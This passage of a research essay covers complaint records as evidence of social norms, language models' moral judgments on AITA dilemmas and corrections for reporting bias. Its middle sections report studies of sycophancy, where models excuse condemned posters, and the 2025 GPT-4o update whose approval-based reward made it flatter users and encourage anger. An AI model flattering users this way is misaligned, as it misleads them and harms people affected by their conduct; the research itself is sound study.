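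A count of removals would exaggerate how common pornographic links were compared with misogynistic slurs. Some comments that stayed up may not have violated the norms where they were posted, because some subreddits deliberately allow vulgar language. Park and colleagues took their eight norms from the earlier study of removals, so they could measure how often moderators enforced those norms but could not discover norms that moderators never enforced.

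### What readers reward

Upvotes record approval in some of the same subreddits. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,000 comments from 80 of them, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. A language model named up to three qualities that might explain each comment's popularity. Two people checked a sample and found that 77% of the named qualities were present in the comments.

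Readers in nearly every subreddit rewarded humour and comments they could relate to. But in most of the subreddits with a clear result for kindness, comments that were more supportive, agreeable and polite were less likely to be among the most upvoted.

The removals would show none of this, since moderators do not delete comments for failing to be funny. But upvotes are poor evidence of obligations. Readers who upvote a joke do not think that everyone has a duty to make one, and those who upvote a polite comment may like its content more than its politeness. Goyal and colleagues could not tell from a comment's text alone whether it followed its subreddit's rules. Removals, unlike upvotes, show what moderators do not allow, even if nobody wrote the rule down.

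Readers and moderators do not always agree, either. The language model identified no good reason for the popularity of 135 comments. The researchers read its explanations and found that the most common were offensive language and personal attacks. Some readers had rewarded the kind of comment that moderators across Reddit remove. The real disagreement may be larger, because Goyal and colleagues excluded comments that moderators had removed. If readers liked a cruel joke before a moderator removed it, the record of removals would include the joke but not show that they had liked it.

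Most ordinary comments are in neither record. Someone who answers a question accurately and politely usually gives a moderator no reason to act and may get only a few upvotes. Much of following a subreddit's norms consists of writing comments like these. A researcher who wanted to study them would have to sample comments regardless of how people reacted.

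## What do language models learn from such records?

Jiang and colleagues built the Commonsense Norm Bank to train Delphi, a language model that gives a moral verdict on any act a person describes. They put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Delphi is far weaker than current models, but its makers knew exactly which moral judgments they had trained it on. Companies train today's chatbots on much of the public internet, including forums such as AITA, and then adjust them with other data. Researchers can test how these models judge everyday conduct, but they can rarely trace an answer to a particular record.

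### Delphi and its moral textbook

Delphi started as T5, a Google model trained on general text. Other researchers had trained T5 further on commonsense questions, and Jiang and colleagues then trained that version on the Norm Bank. The finished model could take some account of context. Its output for killing a bear was "it's wrong", but it rated killing a bear to save a child as okay and killing one to please a child as wrong.

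In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of examples held back from training. GPT-3 matched 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 matched 79.5%. But only Delphi was trained on the same crowdworkers' wording and habits. The score also depends on what counts as a match. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi was right 94.5% of the time when it only had to separate bad acts from all others, but 80.4% when it also had to separate good acts from merely permissible ones.

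Much of Delphi's moral knowledge probably came from the general text and commonsense questions it was trained on, rather than from the Norm Bank. With only 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training examples, fewer than 2,000 judgments, it already scored 86.9%. Delphi also learned little from complaints, because about 1.5 million of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million entries come from Social Chemistry's crowdworkers, not from AITA's verdicts.

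Small changes in wording could reverse Delphi's verdicts. According to an October 2021 news report in the AI Incident Database, Delphi condemned drunk driving but approved of "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". Adding "if it makes everyone happy" could make it approve even of genocide. Jiang and colleagues note that the Norm Bank had too few questions that weigh a terrible act against some benefit. Hardly anyone asks whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, so a collection of everyday judgments contains little about it.

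Delphi also reproduced prejudice. The researchers combined 213 social identities with 38 statements of human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those about people's economic position. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall share fell to 0.2%. Delphi may have mixed up the rights that people have in practice with those they should have, which resembles confusing a descriptive norm with an injunctive one.

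Other errors reflected who the crowdworkers were and what they had judged. Most were white Americans, and Delphi called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. *A Word on Machine Ethics* notes that Delphi also called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone allergic to soy, and told Mormons not to drink coffee. The first is medical advice and the second a religious rule, but the Norm Bank did not provide a way to distinguish either from a moral judgment.

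### Predicting what most people think

Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's low score as a sign that developers would have to teach models morality explicitly. Later general-purpose models make such teaching look less necessary, at least for everyday manners. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate the appropriateness of 50 cases from 0 to 9, and asked models to estimate the average rating of every case.

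GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. Each of the 555 people was further off. When answers from models released later in 2025 were rounded to whole numbers, as people's were, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while people gave their own ratings. Suppose half the raters give an act 4 and the other half give it 8. The average is 6, so every rater is off by 2 points, even if they all know how opinion divides. A model that answers 6 has no error. Strimling and colleagues argue that people's ratings are themselves estimates of a shared standard, but acknowledge that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

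Complaints are unlikely to be the main source of this ability, because the survey covered acts that people rarely object to, such as reading in a park, and others that rarely happen, such as fighting at a job interview. The models presumably also drew on novels, advice columns, film scripts and much else. Such texts have selection problems too. People gave kissing at the movies an average rating of 4.6, but GPT-4.5 estimated 7.4, and the other three models' estimates were also too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films show many romantic scenes in cinemas but few people nearby being annoyed by them.

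The models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.60 between pairs of models, so asking several models would not remove them. Three of the four models greatly underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church, perhaps because people thought of hymns and prayers while the models' estimates reflected reading as a private distraction.

### When people disagree

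AITA is a harder test, since people mostly bring doubtful cases to it. A model may also have already seen a post together with its verdicts. To reduce this risk, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took posts from the second half of 2024, used a model to reword them without the forum's jargon, and dropped any that the model still identified as coming from AITA. Only 7.2% remained, a total of 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human verdicts each.

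The researchers asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts. They then compared the share of answers that found the author's conduct acceptable:

gap = | share of people who accept − share of the model's answers that accept |.

The best single models, from OpenAI's GPT family, had an average gap of 0.25. For example, a model might accept the conduct in 85% of its answers when 60% of readers did. Agreement was good when readers were nearly unanimous, but the gap rose to 0.34 when they were almost evenly split. In those cases, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually that the conduct was acceptable.

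Some of this increase would occur even if a model identified the majority opinion very accurately. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0 when readers were unanimous and 0.5 when they were evenly split. Asking one model 32 times also differs from asking 32 people. When Russo and colleagues drew the answers from a panel of different models, the average gap fell to 0.22, though it was still about 0.3 for evenly divided cases.

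When giving reasons for their judgments, people and models mostly mentioned the same leading values, but the ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. So a tenant who asks a model about a noisy party may hear a lot about autonomy and care, and less about the wider range of specific concerns that a group of neighbours would raise.

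Models also disagree with one another. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave three models the 1,000 most disputed AITA posts from a set of 3,272. Before seeing each other's answers, pairs of models agreed on only 53–66% of the posts. GPT-4.1 blamed the other person in about 79–85% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about 51–56%. All three were trained on large amounts of web text, so if AITA threads were the main influence on their verdicts, they would presumably agree more often. Later stages of training, which differ between companies, may explain much of the gap, but the study did not test this.

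### How easily a verdict changes

A single model can also give different verdicts on the same conflict. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 and had a model rewrite each one in 11 ways that kept the conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the conflict intact. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5) then judged the originals and the rewrites. The researchers also varied how they asked for a verdict, using a smaller sample for the last three rows of the table.

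| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| The model got the post with no instructions | 55.0% |

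Trivial edits changed verdicts no more than asking the same question again did. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, and the third-person versions were the least stable, with 27.3% of verdicts changing. These rewrites also removed AITA's phrasing. That phrasing may prompt a model to answer in the forum's style, which would be an effect of training on AITA. The study could not separate the effect of removing the phrasing from the effect of changing the narrator.

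Narrators who defended themselves could receive harsher verdicts. In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault, but three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all posts, such statements increased the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Saying that other people blamed the narrator increased it by 4.3 points.

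Emotional words can also shift a model's judgment. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 contested AITA titles from Social Chemistry and added a feeling to each, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy." Seven models rated how acceptable the acts were from 1 to 7. Positive feelings raised the ratings of the most sensitive model, the small Qwen-3-8B, by 1.21 points, and negative feelings lowered them by 1.15. The ratings of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted much less. In a separate set of claims about what people deserve, added emotions reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases.

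Human raters' verdicts did not shift systematically with emotion, though some response to it could be sensible, since someone who cuts off a relative with joy may have different motives from someone who does it with sadness. Saim and Jiang suggest that models learn links between feelings and verdicts from emotional discussions online, but they did not trace the effect to any training data. If they are right, a model trained on records of outrage might learn to treat an angry tone as evidence of wrongdoing.

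In these experiments the emotion belonged to the person who acted. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) instead added unrelated passages, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and tested four models on 500 Norm Bank questions and 250 AITA posts. Unpleasant passages made Gemma-3-4B 7.1 percentage points more likely to say that everyone in an AITA story was at fault. Effects on the short Norm Bank questions were larger and more consistent, but the passages had little effect on GPT-4.1 in either set. The other three models were small, so irrelevant moods may be a minor problem for the strongest models. Changes in point of view, however, affected all four of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's larger models.

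People also change their verdicts. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2,159 people each judged two AITA dilemmas and then judged them again. Without any information about others' opinions, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident. When participants saw how AITA users had split, 15.9% weakened. These rates are not directly comparable with the models', because they include drops in confidence and the stories stayed the same. But they do show that people's judgments of the same case can shift without any new argument, so reacting to others' opinions is not peculiar to models.

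### Why good averages and unstable verdicts can coexist

A model can estimate average opinion well and still give unreliable verdicts on single cases. Suppose a change of wording lowers its estimate of the share of readers who would blame an author by 10 points. The verdict stays the same if the estimate falls from 90% to 80%, but reverses if it falls from 55% to 45%.

Many of the 555 cases in the survey were clear, so a model can explain most of the variation by separating cases nearly everyone accepts from those nearly everyone rejects. Strimling and colleagues also asked one fixed question and averaged five answers per case, which removes some of the instability. AITA has far more borderline cases. As this account predicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models changed 54.0% of their verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 8.9% of their verdicts against the other person.

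The managing agent would therefore do better to ask a model how acceptable most tenants would find a party at half past ten, repeating the question in different words several times, than to ask it once who was right on Saturday. The answer would still describe something like average American opinion rather than the norms of this building.

Close cases are only part of the explanation. When the models received a post with no instructions, the share of answers blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict, mostly offering support and practical advice instead. Another model sorted these free-form answers into verdicts. Human checkers often disagreed about the exact category but agreed 88.7% of the time on whether an answer blamed the narrator. People who consult a chatbot about a quarrel rarely ask it to choose from a list of verdicts, so the free-form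 answers are probably closer to what they get.

### Excusing people the crowd condemned

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user excessively. AITA posts can be used to measure this by checking whether a model excuses someone the forum condemned. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 2,000 posts in which the top comment had found the poster at fault. The models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average, with a range of 18% to 65% across models. In one post, a visitor to a park without bins had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top comment said that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

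That count was cautious, because it did not treat an answer as clearing the author if it admitted any wrongdoing by them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 cases in which the author had been condemned. On average, the models affirmed the author's conduct in 51% of cases. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context makes models even more flattering.

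Not all of this is flattery. A verdict taken from the top comment doesn't show how many readers disagreed with it. If 30% of readers sided with a condemned author, a model that matched the readers' split would clear that author 30% of the time. Some of the remaining errors could be ordinary mistakes, but those would wrongly condemn other authors about as often. The errors seem to lean toward clearing the author. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed how they asked for a verdict, 1,715 answers went from blaming the author to clearing them, and only 395 went the other way.

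Training on people's preferences is a likelier source of at least part of this leniency than AITA itself. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that the collections of preferences developers use to adjust models also reward flattering answers. AITA could still contribute, because its readers clear posters much more often than they blame them, and a model that learned only this overall pattern would lean towards acquittal. But the forum blamed the posters in these particular cases, so a model that copied its verdicts on them would have done the same.

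Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set one version of the chatbot to flatter and the other not to. Compared with people who talked to the other version, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The results followed the same pattern in a similar experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts.

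### Thumbs-down as a complaint

A user who clicks thumbs-down makes a small complaint about a model's conduct, and developers can train on millions of such clicks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update had also encouraged users' anger and impulsive actions.

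OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, which are scored on several measures of quality, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total score is *r* = *q* + λ*u*, where *q* is the main measure of quality, *u* is how much users like the answer, and λ is the weight given to *u*. The music-lover asks whether the party was too loud. An honest answer has *q* = 1 and *u* = 0.4, and a flattering one has *q* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.9.

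| Weight on users' liking | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| λ = 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.42 |

Training favours honesty at the lower weight and flattery at the higher one, although neither the users nor the answers have changed.

Besides training on the clicks, the update changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. In a shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Before the launch, a small group of users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment. Since it had also trained the model on users' approval, this check was unlikely to reveal that the approval was the problem.

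Developers can also look for complaints in what users write. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to find expressions of satisfaction, such as "thank you", and dissatisfaction, such as "revise it". GPT-4's agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. People agreed with each other about as well, so dissatisfaction seems harder for people to recognise too. A user who writes "revise it" may be annoyed or may just want another draft.

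Training on such feedback has had mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an answer that had failed to satisfy the user. Models trained on the feedback improved on one standard test but not on a harder one. When a stronger model revised an answer in light of a complaint, the result was not necessarily better than when it answered afresh without the complaint. Users also want different things, and some complaints are about an earlier answer, not the latest one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that feedback contains information that models cannot find for themselves.

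Users' dissatisfaction would be a poor record of moral norms even if models recognised it perfectly, because most of it concerns whether an answer was useful. It also leaves out the people most affected by bad moral advice. If a chatbot tells a music-lover that their loud party was fine, they may click thumbs-up, but the neighbour who lay awake never sees the answer and so cannot rate it.

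## Can the distortions be corrected?

A managing agent wants to know whether loud music or smoking in the stairwell bothers more of the 200 households in a block. Every household has witnessed both. The agent's log contains 120 complaints about loud music, 90 from one household and 30 from 20 others. It also contains 12 complaints about smoking, each from a different household.

Some households disapprove without complaining, and the share may differ between the two breaches. Suppose 30% of the households that mind noise complain about it, but only 10% of those that mind smoking do, perhaps because the smoker has usually gone before anyone opens a door. Then about 21 / 0.3 = 70 households mind the noise and 12 / 0.1 = 120 mind the smoking. If 20% of those that mind smoking complain, only 60 households mind it.

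| What the agent counts | Noise | Smoking | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 120 | 12 | Noise |
| Households that complained | 21 | 12 | Noise |
| Households that mind, if 30% report noise and 10% report smoking | 70 | 120 | Smoking |
| Households that mind, if 30% report noise and 20% report smoking | 70 | 60 | Noise |

Whether more households mind the noise or the smoking depends on how likely they are to report each, which the log does not record. The log shows only that between 21 and 200 households mind the noise and between 12 and 200 mind the smoking. But the agent does not need to know both reporting rates exactly. More households mind the smoking if those who mind the noise are more than 21 / 12 = 1.75 times as likely to report it as those who mind the smoking, so a rough estimate of that ratio may be enough. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) describes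 formal versions of this check, which calculate how inaccurate the measurement would have to be to explain away a result.

Researchers have tried some corrections on complaints or similar reports from the public. Other methods come from medicine, paid online work and voting theory, and would need testing on complaints before anyone relied on them.

| Method | Distortion it treats | Extra data it needs | Where researchers have used it |
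|---|---|---|---|
| Counting complainants | A few people who complain very often | Who made each complaint | Airport noise |
| Weighting by reporting rate | Unequal willingness to report | The reporting rate for each group and kind of wrong | Consumer fraud |
| Duplicate reports | Incidents that nobody reports | Which reports concern the same incident | City repair requests |
| Independent inspections | Unequal reporting between areas | Ratings made regardless of complaints | City repair requests |
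| Direct surveys | Disapproval that nobody voices | Answers from people chosen regardless of complaints | Noise annoyance, everyday manners |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Silence mistaken for approval | Details of cases that drew no complaint | Medicine, advertising, toxic comments |
| Models of complainant bias | Careless or hostile complainants | Several people's judgments of the same acts | Paid online work, news flags |
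| Median rules | Exaggeration | A rating from everyone concerned | Mostly theory |

### Counting people instead of complaints

Airports publish some of the best evidence on repeat complaints. The Metropolitan Airports Commission's *2025 Annual MSP Complaint Data Report* (2026) covers aircraft noise around Minneapolis–St Paul, where 1,195 households made 182,657 complaints in 2025. Ten of those households made 46% of the complaints. Counting complaints gives a different picture from counting households of which places have the most trouble and whether it is getting worse.

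| City | Complaints, 2024 | Households, 2024 | Complaints, 2025 | Households, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendota Heights | 2,370 | 53 | 42,017 | 72 |
| Minneapolis | 28,890 | 389 | 31,362 | 388 |
| Saint Louis Park | 54,941 | 33 | 1,943 | 37 |

Mendota Heights had the most complaints in 2025, but more than five times as many households complained in Minneapolis. In Saint Louis Park, complaints fell by 96% in a year while the number of complaining households rose from 33 to 37. Anyone who looked only at the total number of complaints would have thought the noise there had nearly stopped.

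A single person can also change a national figure. Australia's Aircraft Noise Ombudsman's *July-September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) records 16,649 complaints, up from 3,711 in the previous quarter. One person made 14,598 of the 16,649. In the United States, nine people in five postal areas submitted about 40% of the complaints and inquiries that the Federal Aviation Administration received in 2025, according to its *Responding to the Nations Noise Concerns 2025* (2026).

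Counting households is easy, but it requires names or addresses, which anonymous logs lack. It also doesn't help against organised campaigns, such as the one behind the American broadcasting complaints. And it discards how often each household complained, which matters for some purposes. A household that complained 90 times may have lost sleep on 90 nights. The agent should count it once when estimating how many households mind, but should consider all 90 complaints when deciding whose bedroom to soundproof.

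### Weighting each complainant

Dividing by the reporting rate, as in the block, is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting. Each complainant stands for several people who disapprove, and stands for more of them if people like that complainant rarely speak up. If complainant *i* had a probability *eᵢ* of reporting, the estimated number of people who disapprove is

N = Σ 1/eᵢ,

added up over everyone who complained. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call *e* the propensity score, meaning the chance that a true case enters the record, given its characteristics.

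Reporting rates can differ between residents of the block as well as between offences. Suppose that owners who mind the smoking report it 15% of the time and renters 5%, and that the 12 complainants are nine owners and three renters. The estimate is 9 / 0.15 + 3 / 0.05 = 60 + 60, or 120 households. Renters made a quarter of the complaints but are half of the households that mind. Raval used this general kind of correction to reweight American fraud complaints.

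Large weights make the estimate unstable, since one more complaint from a renter would add 20 households. Even if the agent knew that the overall complaint rates were exactly 30% for noise and 10% for smoking, chance would still affect the estimates. If 120 households minded the smoking, the number complaining would typically vary by about three either side of 12, which would move the estimate by about 33 households. The noise estimate would typically vary by about 13. The apparent gap of 50 households between the two offences could therefore be partly due to chance. A group that never complains gets no weight, because the log contains no complaints from it to count.

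Surveys can supply reporting rates, but only if they cover the right kind of complaint. 4NI's *A third of Britons troubled by noisy neighbours* reports a government survey in which as many as two in five people annoyed by noise had complained to their neighbours, the council or the police, and 28% had complained to the person making it. Far fewer people complain to an authority. BRE's *The UK National Noise Attitude Survey 1999/2000* found that only a small proportion of those bothered by neighbours' noise had complained to the council's environmental health department. Tables from the pollster Ipsos list 499 people who had complained to the person making the noise and only 76 who had complained to a landlord.

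The managing agent would therefore go wrong by using one rate for every kind of complaint. The error would be obvious if the agent assumed that 4% of annoyed households write in, because 21 complainants would then imply 525 annoyed households in a block of 200. But a wrong rate of 15% would give 140, which would look plausible.

### What a second report reveals

Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg found a way to estimate one kind of reporting rate from the reports alone. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, they prove that a city cannot separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them if it discards duplicate reports. It can if it keeps the duplicates, because the first report of a fallen tree shows that the tree is there, and any later reports show how quickly people report it.

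They assume that reports of an incident arrive independently and at a steady average rate λ. For each incident, they start counting just after the first report and stop when an inspector or repair crew arrives, or after a fixed period. In the simplest version, the estimate is

λ = total number of later reports / total time spent counting.

Suppose people dump three mattresses in the block's yard. After its first complaint, one stays for 10 days and draws no more complaints, another stays for 20 days and draws two more, and the third stays for 30 days and draws one more. The complaint rate is then λ = 3 / 60 = 0.05 a day, and the average wait for a first complaint is 1/λ = 20 days. The chance that a mattress draws at least one complaint within *T* days is 1 − e^(−λT), which is 78% for a mattress left for 30 days. If every mattress stayed that long, the agent would know that about 22 in 100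 never reached the log.

Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020, mostly through 311, the city's non-emergency services line. In this version, the rate could vary with the kind of problem, the condition of the tree and the neighbourhood. The table shows some of the estimated average delays before the first report.

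| Problem with a tree of average size | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People in Manhattan reported similar problems about twice as fast as people in Queens. People reported illegal damage, the closest of the three types of problem to a breach of a norm, at less than a third of the rate for hazards. Rates were also higher in areas with more graduates, higher incomes and a larger white share of residents, after allowing for population density. A separate analysis of more than 900,000 reports in Chicago also found large differences between neighbourhoods, though some of the demographic patterns differed.

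Tropical Storm Isaias brought down trees at a roughly known time on 4 August 2020, which allowed the researchers to test the method. When they sorted the resulting incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the predictions correlated at 0.88 with the groups' true average delays. For single incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing kinds of problem than at estimating when a particular problem began.

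The method has several requirements that complaints about conduct may not meet. The city has to record which reports are duplicates, and the people who make them must act independently. Liu and colleagues say that it suits public problems such as potholes, but not private ones such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to one another. They also had to allow that some incidents could never draw a second report, for example because an official had marked the spot as already reported. In their main model, about two thirds of incidents were of this kind.

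Norms pose a further difficulty. A fallen tree is a problem whether or not passers-by mind it, but the rate at which people report a party depends on both how many mind it and how readily those people complain. If 21 of 200 households report the same party, 70 households may mind and 30% of them report it, or 140 may mind and 15% report it. Duplicates would look the same in either case, so the agent can use them to estimate how many parties the log missed, but not how many households disapproved.

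The correction also has to come before any other calculation that uses complaint totals. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a paper on how New York sorts its complaints, notes that a fairness measure that divides by the number of complaints inherits the disparities in reporting. An agent who acted on 90% of the complaints from each staircase would seem to treat the staircases equally, even if the tenants on one of them rarely complained.

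### Checking reports against inspections

A city can also send inspectors to places whether or not anyone has complained. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million New York reports, covering 139 kinds of problem, with about a million inspections, covering only five. They removed inspections prompted by complaints, since those would have reintroduced the reporting bias. For rats, they kept only inspections from sweeps of many buildings in the same area.

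Their model treats the chance of a report as

Pr(report) = σ(α·r + θ·X),

where *r* is the true condition, *X* describes the area's residents and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Where inspectors have measured *r*, the model can learn α and θ, which describe how people report. It then uses them to estimate conditions in places that inspectors have not visited.

Estimates based on reports alone had a correlation of 0.10 with later inspection ratings, compared with 0.53 for estimates that used both sources. But the model that used only reports was better at predicting future reports, at 0.54 against 0.24. A developer who chose between the models by how well they predicted new complaints would therefore have picked the one that was less accurate about the condition of the streets.

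For the 134 kinds of problem that had no inspections, Balachandar and colleagues assumed that people's reporting behaviour was about the average for the five that did. The same shortcut could mislead the managing agent. If the agent knew the 30% rate for noise and used it for smoking too, the estimates would be 70 households for noise and 40 for smoking. Smoking would still rank below noise, because using a single rate for both offences always gives the same order as counting complainants.

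### Asking people directly

The agent can ask the tenants whether smoking in a stairwell is wrong, which no inspector can measure. Fields (1993) argued in *Community annoyance by aircraft noise* that rigorous surveys, not complaints, give the most direct evidence of how noise affects residents.

In the block, the agent might choose 50 households at random and find that 20 mind the noise and 28 mind the smoking. This suggests totals of 80 and 112, each give or take about 24. The reporting rates would then be 21 / 80, or 26%, for noise and 12 / 112, or 11%, for smoking. The agent has answered the original question without using the log, though with some doubt about which total is larger. It can also apply the rates to next year's complaints without another survey, as long as tenants' willingness to complain has not changed.

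The log may also contain complaints about things the agent had not thought to ask about in the survey, such as a neighbour's drone outside a bedroom window. These complaints can suggest new survey questions, and the answers can then show how widely people share the objection.

The largest survey of this sort so far is *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). Its 25,422 participants in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do 15 things, such as singing, arguing or eating, in ten situations, such as a funeral, a library or a bus. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Participants could rate an act without having witnessed it, been angered by it or complained about it, so the survey covers acts that people rarely commit, such as shouting in anger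 at a job interview.

Societies differed in how permissive they were overall, but largely agreed on which combinations were better or worse. Norms had changed little since a similar survey in 2000–2003. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, and flirting had become less acceptable in most. Both changes were small, at 0.56 and 0.34 points on a six-point scale. An older survey, or one from another country, could therefore serve as a first estimate where there is no recent local one.

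How well such an estimate carries over from one situation to another depends on why people object to the act. The researchers asked some participants what the main problem with each act was. Whether people called an act vulgar depended almost entirely on the act itself. The situation and its interplay with the act accounted for only 9% of the variation, compared with 60% for whether people called an act inconsiderate. Noise is mostly a matter of consideration, and none of the ten situations was a block of flats, so the agent would need to ask about music in this building at this hour.

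The study used convenience samples, and more than half of the participants were students. The published analysis covers what people find inappropriate but not what they do about it, so estimating a reporting rate would also require complaint records from the same population. Participants gave their own opinions, so an agent who wants to know what tenants believe *others* expect, as with the landlords and unmarried couples, has to ask that separately.

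### Treating silence as unknown

Some machine-learning methods address the same problem as the complaint log's in other fields. A medical record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Positive-unlabelled learning therefore treats the diagnosed patients as definite cases and the others as unknown. The learning agents of Vinitsky and colleagues, by contrast, recorded each unused opportunity to sanction as approval.

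Bekker and Davis write *y* = 1 for a true case, *s* = 1 for a recorded one and *x* for its details. The simplest assumption is that every true case has the same chance *c* of being recorded, whatever its details. It follows that

Pr(y = 1 | x) = Pr(s = 1 | x) / c.

Suppose the block has a party room with a booking sheet, so the agent knows about every party. Tenants complained about 6% of the parties that ended before midnight and 24% of those that ended later. If *c* is 0.3, then 20% of the early parties and 80% of the late ones broke the norm. If *c* is unknown, the agent can still conclude that late parties were four times as likely to break it. Without the booking sheet, the agent could not have calculated either complaint rate from the log.

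The assumption that every breach is equally likely to be recorded is often false. Tenants may put up with a mild breach at ten o'clock but complain about a flagrant one at two, so the record will underrepresent the borderline cases, which a newcomer most needs to learn about. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) let the chance of being recorded depend on a case's details. They found that allowing for such selection improved their classifiers even when they did not know how it worked, though they then needed other assumptions. All these methods also assume that every recorded case is genuine, so a classifier would learn from a complaint about a party that never happened as if it described a real breach.

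Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, showed that it is possible to compare two groups with different reporting rates without knowing either rate. They assume that the chance of a record is the product of two parts, one that depends only on the details of the case and one that depends only on the group:

Pr(s = 1 | x, group) = Pr(y = 1 | x) × Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, group).

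An invented comparison of two staircases shows how this works. All parties are either moderate or loud.

| | East staircase | West staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parties that were moderate | 75% | 25% |
| Share that were loud | 25% | 75% |
| Moderate parties that drew a complaint | 10% | 2% |
| Loud parties that drew a complaint | 40% | 8% |

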